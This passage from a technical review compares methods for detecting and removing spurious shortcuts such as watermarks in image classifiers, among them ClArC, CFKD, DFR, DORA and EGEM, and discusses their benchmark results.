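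Class artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods for removing a cue that somebody has already found. Anders and colleagues introduced it in the same work that found the carton watermark. As Delzer and Bender explain, the user marks which images of one class contain the cue, and then compares the activations of the two groups in a chosen layer. In one common version, the direction that represents the cue is the covariance between the activations and the marks, divided by the variance of the marks. For a yes-or-no mark, this is the difference between two averages:

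$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mid\text{tag}]-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mid\text{no tag}]$$

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) scales **v** to length 1 and inserts a layer that makes the replacement

$$\mathbf{a}\leftarrow\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}(\mathbf{a}-\bar{\mathbf{a}})$$

where **ā** is the average for images without the cue. After this, every image has the same position along **v** as an average clean image.

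Suppose that in the horse detector the shape and tag neurons have activations of 2 and 0 for untagged horses and 2 and 1 for tagged ones. The difference is (0, 1), so the new layer holds the tag neuron at 0 and changes nothing else. The horse score of a tagged cat falls from 3 to 0, and the neuron for horses seen from behind keeps its full signal. P-ClArC removes only one direction, whereas PCA-EGEM weakens all directions except those in which the approved images vary. This makes P-ClArC more precise when the user has found the tag. But if none of her images has a tag, P-ClArC can't compute the average for tagged images, so it has no direction to remove and leaves the network unchanged.

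Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) also depends on the direction **v**. It trains the network further with a penalty on how much the class scores change when the activations move along **v**.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer and doesn't need a direction. It assumes that the network has already learned the valid features and that only the last layer gives the cue too much weight. The user retrains that layer on a set with equal numbers of tagged horses, untagged horses, tagged cats and untagged cats, so the rarest combination limits the size of the set. With no tagged cats, a balanced set would be empty, which is why Linhardt and colleagues could only test a version without the balancing (Ridge, in the benchmarks above). Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) gives extra weight during training to the group on which the network currently performs worst,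 and it needs a group label for every training and validation image.

Other methods for known cues have similar requirements. The method in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* came within 0.7 points of a network trained on clean digits, but it needs the training set and a mask of the watermark. The subspace method of Chormai and colleagues needs images with the cue.

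A user with unlabeled images could try to get the labels by grouping the heatmaps with spectral relevance analysis. Delzer and Bender got consistently accurate labels this way only for a synthetic dataset of colored squares. In one set of portraits, the analysis put 30 pictures into the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only 20 percent of the pictures belonged there. In another, it grouped the portraits by background color when the cue under study was the person's sex.

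### Correcting a model that others build on

Kauffmann and colleagues show that a user can sometimes find and remove a cue without labels for either the cue or the task. Besides the medical model behind the COVID-19 detector, they examined three general image models trained without class labels. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins learned to recognize that two crops come from the same picture. They used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar.

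CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because both had lettering in the lower left corner. On photographs of fish, all three models responded to the people in the picture and hardly at all to the fish. Classifiers built on the models had the same weaknesses. Adding a logo to every truck photograph lowered the CLIP classifier's accuracy from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. When all the fish photographs included people and the classes were rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 percent for BarlowTwins. A network trained with labels was generally more stable, which makes it less likely that accuracy fell simply because the new test sets were harder.

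The researchers attribute these shortcuts mainly to the training methods. Text and faces in a picture help to match it with its caption, and a person in the center of a photograph is usually enough to match two crops of it. If the researchers are right, collecting more pictures of the same kind would not fix the problem.

The researchers corrected CLIP by removing the feature maps that responded most to text in one of its early layers. The classifiers built on top needed no changes. EGEM does something similar to a convolutional layer, but it selects channels that are inactive on approved images, whereas the researchers selected channels that responded to a cue they had already detected. A hospital's X-rays with no text on them might leave CLIP's text channels inactive, and EGEM would then weaken those channels. This would be a natural test of EGEM on a foundation model, although a model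 pruned with one hospital's chest X-rays would probably lose features that its other users need.

A second example from the same study shows a kind of failure that EGEM does not address. The researchers built a detector of manufacturing defects that scores a product photograph by its distance from photographs of sound products. It relied partly on very fine pixel detail unrelated to the defects. When they switched to a better resizing method, which smooths such detail away, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The detector got worse because a familiar signal disappeared. A rule that preserves whatever is active on the user's images would have protected the reliance on fine detail, because all of her images contained it. Kauffmann and colleagues modified this detector in a similar way to CLIP. They also found that measuring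 distance with fourth powers of the pixel differences instead of squares made it more robust, because this reduces the influence of the many small differences in the background.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues extended in October 2025, creates the examples that DFR would need. For each image in a set, an image generator makes the smallest change that causes the classifier to switch to another class. A teacher then compares the two versions. If the new picture truly shows the other class, the classifier relied on a valid feature, and the picture is discarded. If only something irrelevant has changed, the picture is added to the training set with the original image's label. The classifier then trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle can repeat.

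In the horse example, adding a copyright tag may be the smallest edit that makes the model classify a cat photograph as a horse. The teacher sees that the animal is still a cat, so the training set gains a tagged cat, even if it had none before and nobody knew about the tags.

The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns what a certain kind of image looks like by learning to remove noise from images. Tiny, meaningless pixel changes often change a classifier's answer, so the diffusion model keeps the edits close to realistic pictures. The procedure also replaces the classifier with a copy that responds more smoothly. It changes one feature at a time and blocks edits it has already made, so that later edits reveal other features.

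These refinements made a large difference in a test on recognizing cancer in microscope images of tissue. CFKD raised the classifier's average accuracy over the four groups from 55.3 to 78.7 percent. Each of three older generation methods used in its place scored between 48.4 and 55.3 percent, so none of them helped.

In most of the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. It stands in for a human expert who can classify every edited picture correctly, which is plausible for smiles but less so for cancer cells. Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images per dataset in the four main tests, with a very strong correlation between cue and class. CFKD scored highest on four of five datasets and slightly below RR-ClArC on the tissue images, even though the competing correction methods that use group labels were given perfect labels.

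CFKD was also tested on UNI, a recent foundation model for tissue images. A simple classifier on top of UNI scored 70.6 percent before correction, 73.6 after DFR and 75.2 after CFKD. UNI was less affected by the shortcut than a small network trained from scratch, but correction still improved its score.

CFKD uses feedback accuracy to decide when to stop. This is the share of edited validation images in which the teacher finds a genuine change of class, and it directly indicates whether the classifier still relies on something irrelevant. EGEM has no equivalent measure, though its user can measure how much pruning harms the model's performance.

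### Can a generator draw a tag it has never seen?

Feedback accuracy is informative only if the generator can produce the cue. Delzer and Bender trained the generator on the same biased images as the classifier. Every portrait in their smile dataset had a watermark of some opacity, so the generator had hundreds of examples to learn from. Bender and colleagues showed that CFKD still works when no image combines the cue with the wrong class, but the cue was still in the data.

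EGEM's user has no tagged images of any class. If she trains a generator on her photographs, it learns that photographs of horses and cats do not have tags. It would then avoid adding tags, because it is designed to keep its edits realistic. She would see cats become horses by changing shape, the teacher would accept the edits, and feedback accuracy would be high. The lack of tagged images, which made the heatmaps look sound, would also make her confident in these results.

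She could instead use a generator trained on a very broad collection of pictures, which probably included copyright tags. Even then, the procedure might not add a tag, because it follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the horse score fastest. The tag neuron outputs zero on an untagged cat photograph, and a ReLU neuron that outputs zero has a gradient of zero, so the gradient does not point toward adding a tag. A smoother copy of the classifier would not necessarily solve this, since a copy trained only on clean photographs would contain little information about the tag neuron. The search might still find lettering if the neuron also responds faintly to fences or stripes.

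Neither paper on CFKD tests a generator trained without the cue, so this argument is untested. Researchers could test it on the MNIST benchmark by training a generator on digits without the corner mark, applying it to the network that relies on the mark, and counting how many edited digits gain the mark.

EGEM would also preserve some shortcuts that CFKD can expose. One of the five datasets contains microscope images of rat ovarian follicles, where the classifier should identify the growth stage from the layers of cells but tends to rely on size. Size, like a background, is present in every image, so EGEM would preserve this shortcut. CFKD can expose it because the generator can enlarge a follicle without adding cells.

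### Searching for outliers without data

DORA is closer to EGEM in purpose because it does not need the user's images to reveal the shortcut. According to Linhardt and colleagues, it looks for candidate spurious features without any data. Once the network is in use, DORA flags inputs whose internal representations are outliers, which may indicate a faulty strategy.

DORA does not change the network, so a horse seen from behind keeps its correct classification even if the system flags it. However, somebody has to decide what to do with each flagged image. Linhardt and colleagues prefer to repair the network once, with no extra processing afterward, and they point out that a sample of clean data allows criteria other than being an outlier. This is an advantage when the shortcut is common, because a network trained on the many watermarked cartons in ImageNet may not represent them as unusual.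 Linhardt and colleagues do not include DORA in their experiments, so how the two approaches compare on the same network is an open question.

### Five methods on the same networks

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study is the broadest comparison of the correction methods described here. They reimplemented DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD and applied each to the same ResNet-18 networks, trained from scratch. They used two versions of each of four binary tasks from the CFKD paper, plus the unmodified follicle data.

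In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98 percent of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, one class has the cue half of the time and the other has it in 2 percent of its images. Each of these datasets has only 800 training and 200 validation images, so each rare group has 8 images for training and 2 for validation. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups on large test sets (a small one for the follicles), with correct group labels supplied to the four methods that need them:

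| Task and cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| The same, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smile; watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| The same, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
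| Blond hair; sex, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| The same, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Cancer; hospital, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| The same, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle stage; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and second in two. RR-ClArC was second overall. The explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, except on the asymmetric cancer images. There, CFKD did not improve the average and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the edited tissue images were realistic. CFKD also required the most computation, since it generated four edited versions of every image.

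The design put DFR at a disadvantage. DFR's developers recommend retraining on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to give all methods the same data. The networks usually classified those 32 images perfectly already, which left almost nothing to learn from.

The study is less independent than its title suggests, because both authors also co-wrote the 2025 CFKD paper. The two papers report identical CFKD scores on the five datasets they share, but other scores differ. The uncorrected follicle network's score rose from 65.9 percent in 2025 to 72.5 in 2026, so the gain from CFKD shrank from 18.0 to 11.4 points. DFR's score on the follicles rose from 73.3 to 82.7 percent, only 1.2 points behind CFKD.

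### Choosing settings with two images

The study's finding about model selection is also relevant to EGEM. If a rare group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and one image changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. A search over many settings will then tend to find one under which the model classifies both images correctly by luck.

Validation scores repeatedly failed to identify the best model. For the asymmetric hair task, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied after the first layer, but best on the test images when applied after the sixth. On the follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6 percent, while one that differed only in how it estimated the cue's direction would have scored 81.1. When RR-ClArC got its labels from spectral relevance analysis, its score on the symmetric smile task fell from 68.7 to 57.0 percent.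 Yet one of its 20 best candidates by validation score would have done about as well as the model chosen with correct labels, so the drop came from model selection rather than the correction itself.

Group DRO gave steadier results, partly because it has few settings to choose, according to Delzer and Bender. This supports EGEM's use of a single number for the strength of pruning in all layers. EGEM's user still has to choose that number, and this is harder in one respect, because Delzer and Bender had two images of each rare group while the user of a third-party model has none.

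### What nobody has compared

Neither the 2026 study nor the CFKD paper tests EGEM. Bender and colleagues list it among methods that identify spurious features and prune them, but the main point of EGEM is to prune without identifying them. A search of preprints found no independent replication of EGEM or PCA-EGEM and no direct comparison with ClArC, CFKD or DORA. The evidence therefore comes from Linhardt and colleagues' own experiments. They mention foundation models as a reason for developing the method, but they tested it on networks that are small by 2026 standards.

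Adding EGEM to the 2026 benchmark as it stands would reveal little, because the user's own images contain the cue in every dataset and EGEM would mostly preserve it. A fairer comparison would have two parts. In the first, every method would get the biased images, and CFKD or ClArC should win. In the second, the researchers would remove every image with the cue from the user's data and from the training set of CFKD's generator. ClArC and standard DFR could not run, and the test would show whether EGEM removes more of the shortcut than CFKD.
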